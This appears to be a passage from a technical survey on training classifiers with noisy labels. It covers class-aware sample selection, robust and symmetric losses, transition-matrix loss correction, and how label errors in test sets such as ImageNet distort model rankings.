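*Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a selection method for datasets with rare classes. The method estimates one overall noise rate η and keeps the (1 − η)N/C images with the lowest losses from each label, where N is the number of images in the dataset and C is the number of classes. If a label has fewer images than this quota, the method keeps all of them. It first rescales all losses to lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't affect which images it selects because the order within each label stays the same.

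Under the CIFAR-10 pattern, the quota would be 4,000 images per label. That is sensible for "automobile" and "frog", but "cat" and "dog" have only 3,000 correctly labelled images each, so at least 1,000 of the images selected for each would be mislabelled.

On artificial datasets, Liu and colleagues tested the method only with uniform noise and classes of unequal size. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise and the most common class 50 times as large as the rarest, the full method averaged 75.4% accuracy over the last ten passes, compared with 55.5% for Co-teaching and 52.2% for plain training. The selection step alone reached 60.7%, but that figure is from its best pass rather than an average over the last ten, so its gain over plain training is probably smaller than it looks.

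The quota protects the rare classes in this test by not filtering them. The dataset has about 14,000 images, so the quota is about 1,120 per label. If the noise is added after the classes are thinned out, six of the ten labels have fewer images than that. The rarest class has 100 images, of which 80 keep their label, and about 310 images from other classes join them. RSL would need to be given the proportion of this label that is wrong, about four fifths, but the quota lets all 390 images into the "clean" set.

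Liu and colleagues recognise that wrong labels will get into the rare classes this way, so they reduce the effect by training on blends of two selected images, with more weight on the image whose prediction is more confident. This raised accuracy from 60.7% to 68.9% in the same test.

### Telling a rare or hard class from a noisy one

When images with a given label have high losses, many of them may be mislabelled, the class may be rare, or its images may be hard to recognise. Liu and colleagues, using CIFAR-100, and Ma and colleagues, using DermaMNIST, found that correctly labelled images of rare classes can have higher losses than mislabelled images of common ones. Ranking images within each label avoids comparing losses across labels, but the method still has to choose how many images to keep, and the losses alone don't show whether the cause is mislabelling, rarity or difficulty.

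The rules above respond to the ambiguity differently, and each can be wrong. SED lowers the threshold for classes the network seldom predicts, which suits a rare class with clean labels but can let wrong labels through when the rare class is also noisy. In the scan example, an ideal network gives the label "diseased" a probability of 0.9 on diseased scans and 0.02 on healthy ones, and SED's threshold for that label would be 0.028. That threshold separates the two groups, but if a real network gave the healthy scans 0.03 instead of 0.02, all 198 wrong labels would pass. Thresholds based on a label's own average instead reject part of every label, even for a hard class whose labels are all correct.

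Checking a small random sample by hand usually shows whether a label's high losses come from wrong labels or from a hard or rare class. If a checker finds 1 error in 30 images, the label's true error rate is probably between 0.6% and 17%, and the class is mainly hard or rare. If the checker finds 15 errors, the range is 33% to 67%, and the label needs a quota.

The same confusion can occur within a single class, and a class quota does not prevent it. In Oakden-Rayner's sample of 50 "pneumothorax" images, 10% of the labels are wrong, so RSL's rule would keep 44 images. If the network finds chest drains easy to recognise and ranks the 40 images that show one first, the rule keeps only four of the ten without a drain. Ranking the two kinds of image separately, with a quota for each, would avoid this if someone has recorded which images show a drain.

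Ma and colleagues, whose benchmark showed selection discarding rare diseases, propose MedSSL, a set of changes to methods that relabel the rejected images, such as DivideMix. MedSSL smooths the labels during warm-up, moving a little of each label's weight to the other classes so that the network doesn't become too confident. It also adds a penalty term to the later training and selects images with a separate threshold for each class. They report that it improves such methods on medical datasets with real noise. Plain training beat DivideMix by 3 to 10 points on those datasets, so MedSSL has to gain more than that to be worth using there.

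### Labels with few images

Class-by-class methods estimate more numbers, each from less data, so the estimates for small classes are poor. BARE is the extreme case because it uses only the images in one batch. If a label appears once, the standard deviation is zero and the threshold equals that image's probability, so the image always passes. If it appears twice, the rule keeps whichever image has the higher probability. With 101 equally common classes and batches of 128, about 28% of the images would be the only one in their batch with their label, and BARE would keep them all.

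Patel and Sastry tested this case on Food-101N, which has 101 classes, using a batch size of 128. The rule still helped, reaching 84.1% accuracy against 81.7% for plain training, perhaps because about 80% of the labels are correct anyway. They suggest filling each batch with images from only a few classes, so that each threshold is based on more images. SED and the neighbour-based method instead avoid the problem by averaging over the whole dataset and many passes.

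Quotas are also unreliable when they come from small audits. If a checker finds 3 errors in 30 images, the share RSL keeps could be anywhere from 69% to 96%. With 30 errors in 300 images, the range narrows to 83–91%.

The ranking also gets worse with less data. Gui and colleagues trained networks on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of a noisy version of CIFAR-10. With more data, the losses of correct and wrong labels were further apart, and the selection was more precise. A class with 80 images will therefore have a less reliable ranking than one with 5,000, even if its quota is correct.

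### Labels that are almost all wrong

A high share of wrong labels does not by itself make the ranking fail. In the scan example, more than two thirds of the "diseased" labels are wrong, yet an ideal network ranks the correct ones first, because the order depends only on the label's column of T.

The order fails when the mislabelled images show something that has no class of its own. Suppose 96% of the images labelled "black-footed ferret" show an animal that appears nowhere else in the dataset. Every image of that animal has this label, so an ideal network gives the label a probability of 1 on those images, and their loss is 0. No true black-footed ferret can have a lower loss, and any that the annotators sometimes called a mink or a weasel will have a higher one. If the class has about 1,280 training images, RSL would keep 41, and most or all of them would show the wrong animal.

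Very heavy noise also hurts in less contrived cases. With uniform noise at a stated rate of 90%, about 81% of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. Gui and colleagues' selection raised the share of correct labels from 19% to 47%. Even so, RSL reached only 39.8% accuracy at its best pass, compared with 44.9% for plain training.

The usual response is to relabel the images, since they are still useful. In that test, RSL with guessed labels reached 48.3%. However, the guesses tend to favour the classes a network finds easy, so SED weights each relabelled image according to its new class. An image gets full weight if the network's confidence is at or above the average for relabelled images of that class. Below the average, the weight falls quickly, reaching 0.14 at two standard deviations. In Sheng and colleagues' test on 50% uniform noise, the weighting added only 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues instead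 leave out relabelled images whose top two predicted classes have stayed close together during training, which raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.4% in the test with the rarest classes.

Relabelling can't correct the ferret labels, because the network's predictions match the wrong labels. An expert could check all 1,280 images in under four hours, at ten seconds each. That would leave about 50 correct photographs, few enough to justify looking for more.

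## Changing the loss to allow for each class's noise

Selection discards correct labels along with wrong ones. Another approach is to train on every example with its observed label and change the loss so that wrong labels do less harm. Some of these losses don't require knowing the noise rates and work best when all classes are equally noisy. Others use the transition matrix T, and with the right matrix a classifier can learn even classes in which most labels are wrong.

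### Losses that need no noise rate

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, identified symmetry as a property that protects a loss against uniform noise. A loss is symmetric if, for every possible prediction, its values under the K possible labels add up to the same constant C.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is symmetric, meaning that its total over all possible labels is the same whatever the network predicts. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the label and 0 for the other classes. This gives 2 − 2u, where u is the predicted probability of the label, so the total over K classes is 2K − 2. The total for cross-entropy varies with the prediction. With ten classes, it is 23.0 if the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, and 41.5 if it gives one class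 0.91 and the others 0.01 each.

The proof is short. Under uniform noise with flip rate η, an image keeps its true label with probability 1 − η and gets each of the other K − 1 labels with probability η/(K − 1). If its loss under the true label is L, its losses under the other labels add up to C − L. The expected loss on the noisy label is therefore

(1 − η)L + η/(K − 1) × (C − L) = ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × L.

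The first term is the same for every network, and the factor in front of L is positive when η is below (K − 1)/K. So the network with the lowest loss on the true labels also has the lowest expected loss on the noisy ones. With ten classes and 40% noise, the noisy MAE is 0.8 plus 0.556 times the clean MAE. This holds even if the classes overlap or the network is too simple to fit them.

### Where the proof breaks

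The proof needs the factor in front of L to be the same for every image. With two classes, and flip rates a for diseased scans and b for healthy ones, the same steps give factors of 1 − 2a and 1 − 2b respectively. For a = 0.40 and b = 0.05, these are 0.2 and 0.9, so an error on a diseased scan counts less than a quarter as much in training as one on a healthy scan. If p is the true probability of disease, the network then predicts disease only when 0.2p > 0.9(1 − p), or p > 0.818, which is the same shifted threshold that cross-entropy gives.

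With more classes, the constant C drops out of the calculation. Under the CIFAR-10 pattern with a flip probability of 0.4, the expected loss for a truck is 0.6 times its loss under "truck" plus 0.4 times its loss under "automobile". The other eight labels don't appear, so knowing the total loss over all ten labels doesn't simplify the expression.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a symmetric loss still tolerates class-dependent noise under three extra conditions. T must be diagonally dominant, the loss under any label must lie between 0 and C/(K − 1), and some network must reach zero loss on the true labels. For an image of class i, substituting C minus the other losses for the true label's loss gives an expected noisy loss of

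Tᵢᵢ × C − Σ (Tᵢᵢ − Tᵢⱼ) × Lⱼ,

summed over the wrong labels j. Diagonal dominance makes every bracket positive, so the expected loss is lowest when each Lⱼ is as large as possible, which is C/(K − 1). The K − 1 wrong labels then use up the whole of C, and the true label has a loss of zero.

MAE meets the second condition, since it never exceeds 2. The third is the hardest to meet because it requires every image to show one definite class, which rules out overlapping classes such as diseased and healthy scans. Under the same conditions, an ideal network trained with cross-entropy makes no mistakes either, so the theorem doesn't guarantee better predictions than ordinary training.

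The practical benefit of MAE is that it slows down memorisation. If the network gives a label a probability of 0.01, cross-entropy changes that label's score with a slope of 0.99 and MAE with a slope of only 0.02. Training with MAE therefore mostly ignores labels the network finds implausible, many of which are wrong. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with randomly generated, diagonally dominant matrices:

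| Dataset | Cross-entropy, clean labels | MAE, clean labels | Cross-entropy, noisy labels | MAE, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 99.2% | 57.8% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| News articles, 50 topics | 91.3% | 87.3% | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 groups | 80.1% | 78.9% | 56.3% | 67.7% |

MAE does much better on all four noisy datasets. But random matrices don't concentrate the errors between similar classes, so this test is easier than one with structured noise.

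Networks trained with MAE learn slowly. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives every label a probability of about 0.01, so the correct labels hardly change the network either. Other symmetric losses have a similar problem. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) trained networks on the clean labels of CIFAR-100 and got 71.4% accuracy with cross-entropy but only 29.5% with normalised cross-entropy, a symmetric version that divides the loss by its total over all labels.

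There are few options for a symmetric loss that is easier to train. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, only one symmetric loss is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downward. This is the unhinged loss, which falls in a straight line as the label's score rises and so has no lower limit. Patrini and colleagues had to add a normalising layer to their networks before they could train with it.

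### What newer losses guarantee and score

Recent losses relax the symmetry condition to make training easier. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this using the variation ratio, which is the steepest slope of the loss divided by the shallowest as the probability u of the label goes from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1 for MAE and infinite for cross-entropy. One of the paper's losses, −ln(u + s), is cross-entropy with a constant s added to the probability, which lowers the ratio to (1 + s)/s.

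They prove that such a loss tolerates the noise if the loss's ratio is no larger than the probability of the correct label divided by the probability of the most likely wrong label. At a flip rate of 40% with ten classes, this limit is 13.5 if the wrong labels are spread evenly and only 1.5 if they all go to one class, so the condition is much harder to meet under structured noise.

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues set s to 4, which gives a ratio of 1.25 and meets the limit. For CIFAR-100 they set s to 0.4, which gives a ratio of 3.5. This meets the limit of 4 for a flip probability of 20%, but not the lower limit for 40%. Meeting the lower limit would require s to be at least 2, which makes the loss almost as hard to train with as MAE.

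Hu and Ma combine two losses. The first is the loss under the observed label minus a share of the average loss under the other labels. If it subtracts the whole average, its values over all labels always sum to zero, so it is symmetric. The second compares the probability of the observed label with that of each other class. They give conditions under which the combination tolerates any noise in which the correct label is more likely than each wrong one, again assuming that every image has exactly one correct class.

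Both papers used the same types of network, and their results for cross-entropy differ by less than half a point, so their scores are comparable. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Wang and colleagues' column is for −ln(u + s) combined with normalised cross-entropy, and Hu and Ma's is for one of their two versions, called BQF:

| Noise | Cross-entropy | Wang and colleagues | Hu and Ma |
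|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, structured, 20% | 83.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, structured, 40% | 73.7% | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100, within groups, 20% | 58.0% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, within groups, 40% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, Worst labels | 62.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100N | 49.3% | 57.4% | 59.8% |

The new losses beat cross-entropy in every comparison, by as much as 20 points, but structured noise remains difficult. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' loss reached 82.3% accuracy with 60% uniform noise but 79.2% with 40% structured noise, even though the structured noise made only 20% of all labels wrong.

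Hu and Ma also tuned their losses separately for each kind of noise, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% structured noise from 81.1% to 84.2%. So these losses work without noise rates, but they are about three points more accurate when tuned for a known kind of noise.

### The unbiased loss for two classes

Loss correction uses the flip rates directly. For two classes, Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with a combination of the losses under both labels. Let L₊ be the loss a scan would have if labelled "diseased" and L₋ the loss if labelled "healthy". With a = 0.40 and b = 0.05, the corrected losses are

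for the label "diseased": (0.95 × L₊ − 0.40 × L₋) / 0.55,

for the label "healthy": (0.60 × L₋ − 0.05 × L₊) / 0.55.

The divisor is 1 − a − b. To check the formula, take a scan that is truly diseased. It is labelled "diseased" with probability 0.60 and "healthy" with probability 0.40, so its expected corrected loss is

(0.60 × 0.95 − 0.40 × 0.05) / 0.55 × L₊ + (−0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.55 × L₋ = L₊.

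The L₋ terms cancel, leaving L₊, the loss under the true label. For a healthy scan, the L₊ terms cancel and leave L₋. The corrected loss, averaged over the noise, therefore equals the clean loss for any prediction, which is why it is called unbiased.

The corrected loss is only right on average. If the network gives a diseased scan a 90% probability of disease, its clean loss is 0.11. The corrected loss is −1.49 if the scan is labelled "diseased" and 2.50 if it is labelled "healthy". Weighted by how often diseased scans get each label, these average to 0.11. But the loss for any single scan can be far off, so a small class may not have enough examples for the errors to cancel.

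### Correcting with one average rate

The average of the two flip rates is 0.225. Using it for both classes gives a corrected loss of (0.775 × the loss under the observed label − 0.225 × the loss under the other label) / 0.55. For a group of similar scans of which a share q are labelled "diseased", the expected corrected loss is

((q − 0.225) × L₊ + (0.775 − q) × L₋) / 0.55.

Training with this loss is the same as training on clean labels in a group where a share (q − 0.225)/0.55 of the scans are diseased. That share is above one half exactly when q is, so the network predicts disease when q is above 0.5, as it would with no correction. The cut therefore stays at a true probability of 0.818, and every estimated probability is too low by 0.318. Any other single rate below one half gives the same cut. For the straight-line loss, van Rooyen and colleagues show that correcting with one shared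 rate only changes the scale of the scores.

Correcting with a uniform noise matrix doesn't change the predictions, even with many classes. The corrected probability of each class is its noisy probability minus a constant, divided by another constant, so the class with the highest noisy probability also has the highest corrected probability.

Errors in separate rates do move the cut. Here are the results of putting different rates into the correction when the true rates are 40% and 5%:

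| Rate used for diseased scans | Rate used for healthy scans | Predicts disease when the true probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0% | 0.818 |
| 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.818 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.591 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.409 |
| 7.7% | 29.6% | 1.02, so never |

An error of ten points in one rate moves the cutoff by about nine points, but the result is still much better than with no correction. The last row uses the wrong-label shares from the example with equal numbers of diseased and healthy scans. Mistaking these shares for flip rates produces a classifier that never predicts disease.

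### Backward and forward correction

Patrini and colleagues extended the correction to many classes in two ways. The backward correction generalises the two-class formula by multiplying the list of losses an image would have under each label by the inverse of T. Under the CIFAR-10 pattern with a flip probability of 0.4, the corrected loss for the label "truck" is 1.67 times the truck loss minus 0.67 times the automobile loss, while the loss for the label "automobile" is unchanged. A truck's expected loss is then 0.6 × (1.67 × truck − 0.67 × automobile) + 0.4 × automobile, which equals the truck loss.

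The forward correction multiplies the network's probabilities by T, which avoids computing T's inverse, but its guarantee is weaker. The backward correction gives the clean loss on average for every network, while the forward correction guarantees only that the best network is the same as with clean labels. Cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities after multiplication by T match those of the noisy labels, and if T has an inverse, only the clean probabilities produce that match. The guarantee therefore assumes that the network is flexible enough to produce the clean probabilities.

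Neither guarantee requires diagonal dominance. Both hold even if 60% of trucks are labelled "automobile", provided T is exact and invertible and the noise depends only on the true class.

Inverting T magnifies errors when two classes exchange many labels. These are the corrected losses for an image labelled "cat" when cats and dogs swap labels:

| Share swapped | Corrected loss for the label "cat" |
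|---|---|
| 20% | 1.33 × cat loss − 0.33 × dog loss |
| 40% | 3 × cat loss − 2 × dog loss |
| 45% | 5.5 × cat loss − 4.5 × dog loss |
| 50% | No inverse exists |

If half of the cats are labelled as dogs and half of the dogs as cats, the labels contain no information about which is which. At swap rates just below 50%, the corrected loss is a small difference between two large numbers. With 40% uniform noise over ten classes, by contrast, the loss for the observed label is multiplied by only 1.72 and the loss for each of the others by −0.08.

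Errors in T grow in the same way. Suppose the true share is 40% and the estimate is 35%. The expected backward loss for a cat is then 0.83 × cat loss + 0.17 × dog loss, as if 17% of cats were still mislabelled. If the estimate is 45%, the expected loss is 1.5 × cat loss − 0.5 × dog loss, and the network can lower it without limit by increasing the dog loss.

The forward correction works better with the second mistake. With an estimate of 35%, the network gives a clear cat an 83% probability of being a cat. With 45%, it can't match the noisy labels exactly, and its closest fit gives cat a probability of 100%, which is correct.

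The negative terms cause problems for large networks even when T is exact. *SIGUA* (2018) notes that the backward correction can drive a flexible network's training loss below zero, which leads to overfitting, and it uses a version that prevents this. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming less noise than estimated.

### True T against estimated T

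Patrini and colleagues ran each correction twice, once with the T they had used to corrupt the labels and once with a T estimated from the noisy labels by the anchor-point method. On film reviews, which are either positive or negative, they flipped 40% of the labels of one class and 5% of the other, the same rates as in the scan example. These are the accuracies on clean test data:

| Data and flip probability | Plain | Backward, true T | Backward, estimated T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
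|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 40% and 5% | 71.4% | 83.6% | 82.3% | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10, structured, 20% | 89.0% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, structured, 60% | 53.6% | 74.3% | 66.7% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, within groups, 20% | 63.5% | 53.8% | 63.8% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-100, within groups, 60% | 17.1% | 36.8% | 18.5% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

The film review results are averages over five runs, but the image results come from single runs, so differences of a point or so between the image results mean little.

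With the true T, the forward correction gave accuracy within about three points of training on noise-free labels in every row. On CIFAR-100 it reached 68.4% with 60% of the labels wrong, compared with 68.5% for plain training on noise-free labels. Even with the true T, the backward correction lowered accuracy under light noise, by nearly ten points on CIFAR-100. Patrini and colleagues think inverting T or changing the shape of the loss makes training harder.

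Estimating T barely hurt performance on the film reviews, but in the last row it made the forward correction slightly worse than plain training. The anchor-point method must fail on that row's noise, because each class loses 60% of its labels to the next class in its group. The images most likely to carry a given label therefore belong to the previous class. The method takes one of them as the anchor point, so every row of its T describes the wrong class.

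The CIFAR-10 results at 60% noise fit the same explanation. Without correction, an ideal network would misclassify all five noisy classes and score 50%, and the real one scored 53.6%. The method should estimate the truck, bird and deer rows correctly, because no other class gets those labels. An ideal network trained with it would then confuse only cats and dogs with each other and score 80%, and the real one scored 77.6%.

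Noisy labels alone can't reveal that most of a class is mislabelled, because the same data would arise if the class names were switched. Someone has to look at the images, but checking a handful per label is enough to notice that most pictures labelled "cat" show dogs.

### Choosing between correction and selection

Correction needs far more numbers than class-by-class selection. T holds 90 flip probabilities for ten classes and 9,900 for 100, although most of them are close to zero under structured noise. Selection needs only one number per label, the share of examples with that label that are mislabelled. The robust losses need no noise rates, so they are the natural choice when nobody can check any labels, as long as each class is still labelled correctly more often than it is mislabelled as any other class.

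Loss correction is the better choice when most of a class is mislabelled and someone has measured T on trusted labels. Suppose 60% of dogs are labelled "cat" and 60% of cats are labelled "dog". A dog labelled "cat" then has an ideal loss of 0.51, while a correctly labelled cat has an ideal loss of 0.92, so selecting low-loss examples keeps the mislabelled dogs. Robust losses also fail, because they favour each class's most common label, which here is the wrong one.

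Correction also suits classes that overlap, because it estimates the true probabilities. Selection moves the cut too, but its position depends on the quotas. In the bell-curve example with flip rates of 40% and 5%, if an ideal network ranked the scans, the quotas of Gui and colleagues would put the cut at a true probability of 0.51 with their usual safety margin and no cap, 0.64 with neither, and 0.32 with both the margin and their default cap. All three are closer to 0.5 than the untreated 0.818, but the method isn't designed to put the cut at 0.5.

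Selection has the advantage when the noise depends on the example, because it evaluates each image separately, while T applies the same noise rates to every member of a class. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that with such noise no method that uses only noisy labels can rule out an error proportional to the average noise rate, even if anchor points exist. Selection therefore also needs the added assumption that wrong labels have high losses. That assumption is weakest for rare classes, but their rows of T are also the hardest to estimate. On medical images with real noise, both kinds of method did worse than plain training.

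Correcting the loss with the matrix T may add little accuracy on real data such as Clothing1M. About 50,000 of that dataset's images have both a noisy and a corrected label, and Patrini and colleagues used these to measure T. Training on the million noisy images gave 68.9% accuracy with plain cross-entropy, 69.1% with the backward correction and 69.8% with the forward correction. Training the forward-corrected network further on the 50,000 corrected labels raised its accuracy to 80.4%, while a network trained on those 50,000 images alone reached 75.2%. Anyone with enough trusted labels to measure T well should therefore train on them too.

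The methods can also work together. When Wang and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy in DivideMix with −ln(u + s), its best accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.7% on the Worst labels of CIFAR-10N and from 71.1% to 71.9% on CIFAR-100N.

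## Testing a classifier when the test labels are noisy too

Researchers usually compare the methods above on test images with trusted labels. Most projects have no such images, so people test on a held-out part of the data they collected, which contains the same kinds of wrong label as the rest.

### What a perfect classifier would score

Suppose the CIFAR-10 test set, with 1,000 images of each class, had the usual noise pattern with a flip probability of 0.4. The label "automobile" would then cover 1,000 automobiles and 400 trucks. A classifier that recognised every image correctly would agree with 1,000 of these 1,400 labels and score 71.4% on them. In general, this classifier's score on the images with a given label is one minus the share of those images that are mislabelled.

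One can also count by prediction and ask how many of the images the classifier calls trucks carry the label "truck". For a perfect classifier, this share is one minus the flip rate:

| Class | Score on images with this label | Predictions of this class that match the label |
|---|---|---|
| airplane, automobile, horse | 71.4% | 100% |
| bird, deer, truck | 100% | 60% |
| cat, dog | 60% | 60% |
| frog, ship | 100% | 100% |

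Scores on a noisy test set therefore aren't comparable across classes. Here a perfect classifier scores 60% on cats, while one that scores 90% on trucks misses a tenth of them. In ImageNet's validation set, where Luccioni and Rolnick found that 92% of the "kit fox" images are mislabelled, a perfect classifier would score 8% on that class.

A classifier that scores above these limits is repeating some of the label errors. If it scores 80% on the images labelled "automobile", it agrees with 1,120 of the labels, so it must be classifying at least 120 trucks as automobiles.

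### When the worse classifier wins

A hypothetical test set contains 2,000 scans, half of them diseased. Annotators labelled 400 of the diseased scans "healthy" and 50 of the healthy scans "diseased". A sensitive classifier detects 900 of the 1,000 diseased scans and wrongly flags 100 healthy ones. A cautious classifier, trained on labels from the same annotators, has learned to call doubtful scans healthy. It detects 700 diseased scans and wrongly flags 20 healthy ones.

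The noisy scores depend on which diseased scans the annotators missed. They may have missed them at random, or they may have missed the 400 faintest, which are also the ones the classifiers find hardest:

| Measure | Sensitive classifier | Cautious classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, true labels | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Balanced error, true labels | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Accuracy, noisy labels, random misses | 72.0% | 73.6% |
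| Balanced error, noisy labels, random misses | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| Accuracy, noisy labels, faint cases missed | 78.0% | 91.6% |
| Balanced error, noisy labels, faint cases missed | 18.1% | 8.2% |

The cautious classifier is worse, but it has the higher noisy accuracy in both cases. If the misses are random, balanced error on the noisy labels ranks the two classifiers correctly, as Menon and colleagues' formula for class-dependent noise guarantees. If the annotators missed the faint cases, the cautious classifier also has a much lower balanced error, because it makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

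Only new labels can reveal this. Suppose an expert rechecks 200 scans labelled "diseased" and 200 labelled "healthy", without seeing the original labels. About 59 of the scans labelled "healthy" will turn out to be diseased. The sensitive classifier will have caught about 44 of them and the cautious one about 15. Scaled up to the full test set, these results give detection rates of about 90% for the sensitive classifier and 70% for the cautious one, and the 20-point gap is accurate to within about 6 points.

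If the disease is rare, such a sample, like the hand audits described earlier, may include none of the diseased scans labelled "healthy". The test then measures how well the classifier does on the cases the annotators caught, and somebody has to look separately for the ones they missed.

### Errors in ten common test sets

Wrong test labels are common even in the datasets that researchers use to compare models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets of images, text and sound. Five Mechanical Turk workers then saw each flagged example next to clear examples of the given class and the class the model preferred. They chose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it as the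 only answer.

For the two largest datasets the workers checked a random sample of the flags, and for the others they checked all of them:

| Test set | Content | Labels flagged | Errors confirmed | Share of all labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
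| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 6,825,383 | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

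The average label error rate is 3.3%, which is a minimum because nobody checked the labels that confident learning did not flag. To estimate how many errors it missed in ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review one flagged and one unflagged image from each class that had both. The experts found problems with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of all images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimated the error rate of the ImageNet validation set at nearly 20%.

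That figure includes many photographs that show two labelled things, so the given label is only one of two right answers. Without those photographs, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of the labels are wrong, close to what later studies found.

### How correction changed the ranking of models

Northcutt and colleagues then scored 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the labels. The ranking hardly changed over the whole test set, but it almost reversed on the 1,428 images where the workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. The larger networks had evidently learned to reproduce ImageNet's labelling mistakes, even on images they had never seen.

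To estimate when this would matter, they removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of corrected images in the test set. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share rose from 2.9% to 9%.

The method used to find the errors may exaggerate the reversal. Images were flagged using a ResNet-50's predictions, and an image entered this group only if workers agreed with the label that network predicted. That favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, and perhaps similar networks such as ResNet-18.

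A newer relabelling avoids this problem, because people looked at every image. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators mark every noticeable object in all 50,000 validation images. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. The table compares models that learned from ImageNet's labels with two that did not, SigLIP2-g, which learned to match images with text, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.4. The last column covers 2,763 images that show one class and had the wrong label:

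| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Accuracy on the mislabelled images, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (ImageNet labels) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EffNet-L2 (ImageNet labels) | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

The order in the last column is the exact reverse of the order by original labels. Over all images, the best two models kept their places, while the models that hadn't learned from ImageNet's labels gained the most. A noisy test set therefore favours a model trained on labels with the same errors. However, the annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, which matches images with text as SigLIP does, and this may have shifted some labels towards SigLIP's answers.

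### Where the errors in corrected test sets gather

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to locate ImageNet's errors. In the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, a harder test set, 6.5% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 11.1% overall. The other 800 classes must therefore average about 12%.

Label errors are far more common among the images that classifiers get wrong. A single ResNet-50 misclassifies a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. The same happens in CIFAR-10's nearly clean test set, where only 0.8% of labels disagree with the most common human answer. Of the 13 images that one of the strictest tests left over, 7 were mislabelled.

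Many of a weak class's misclassified test images are therefore probably labelling mistakes. Test sets built from images that models misclassify have the same problem. Guo found that in one of them, ImageNet-Hard, none of the accepted labels is correct for 32% of the photographs that come from ImageNet.

The scoring method also matters. On those photographs, the accuracy of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo accepted the new labels in addition to the old ones, but this method still gives a model credit for predicting an old label that is wrong. When only classes that are really in the picture counted, the model's accuracy on the images that contain an ImageNet class rose by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. The ten best models moved by at most two places in the ranking.

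Corrected labels can also be wrong. For 86% of images, the new relabelling and an earlier one agree on whether the original label is right. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compared the earlier correction efforts and found that only 33% of the validation images had identical labels in every study that reviewed them. The new labels are probably least reliable for rare animals, where the original errors are worst, because Volkov and colleagues' annotators were not wildlife experts.

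Language models are not yet a safe substitute for people in checking test labels. Guo counted an image as mislabelled when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both flagged its label as wrong. On ImageNet images selected for being hard, this method found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a person who labelled 140 images without seeing the models' answers found that 10% had wrong labels, and the two models had caught only one of these errors.

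### Choosing when to stop training

Networks memorise wrong labels late in training, so practitioners normally keep the model from whichever pass through the training data does best on a validation set, a further held-back part of the data. If the validation labels are noisy, this choice can go wrong.

Under uniform noise, the most accurate network still scores highest, on average, on a noisy validation set. With ten classes and a flip rate of 40%, a correct prediction matches the noisy label 60% of the time and a wrong one 4.4% of the time. The noisy accuracy is therefore 4.4% plus 0.556 times the true accuracy. A five-point difference in true accuracy shrinks to under three points, so the validation set has to be larger to detect it.

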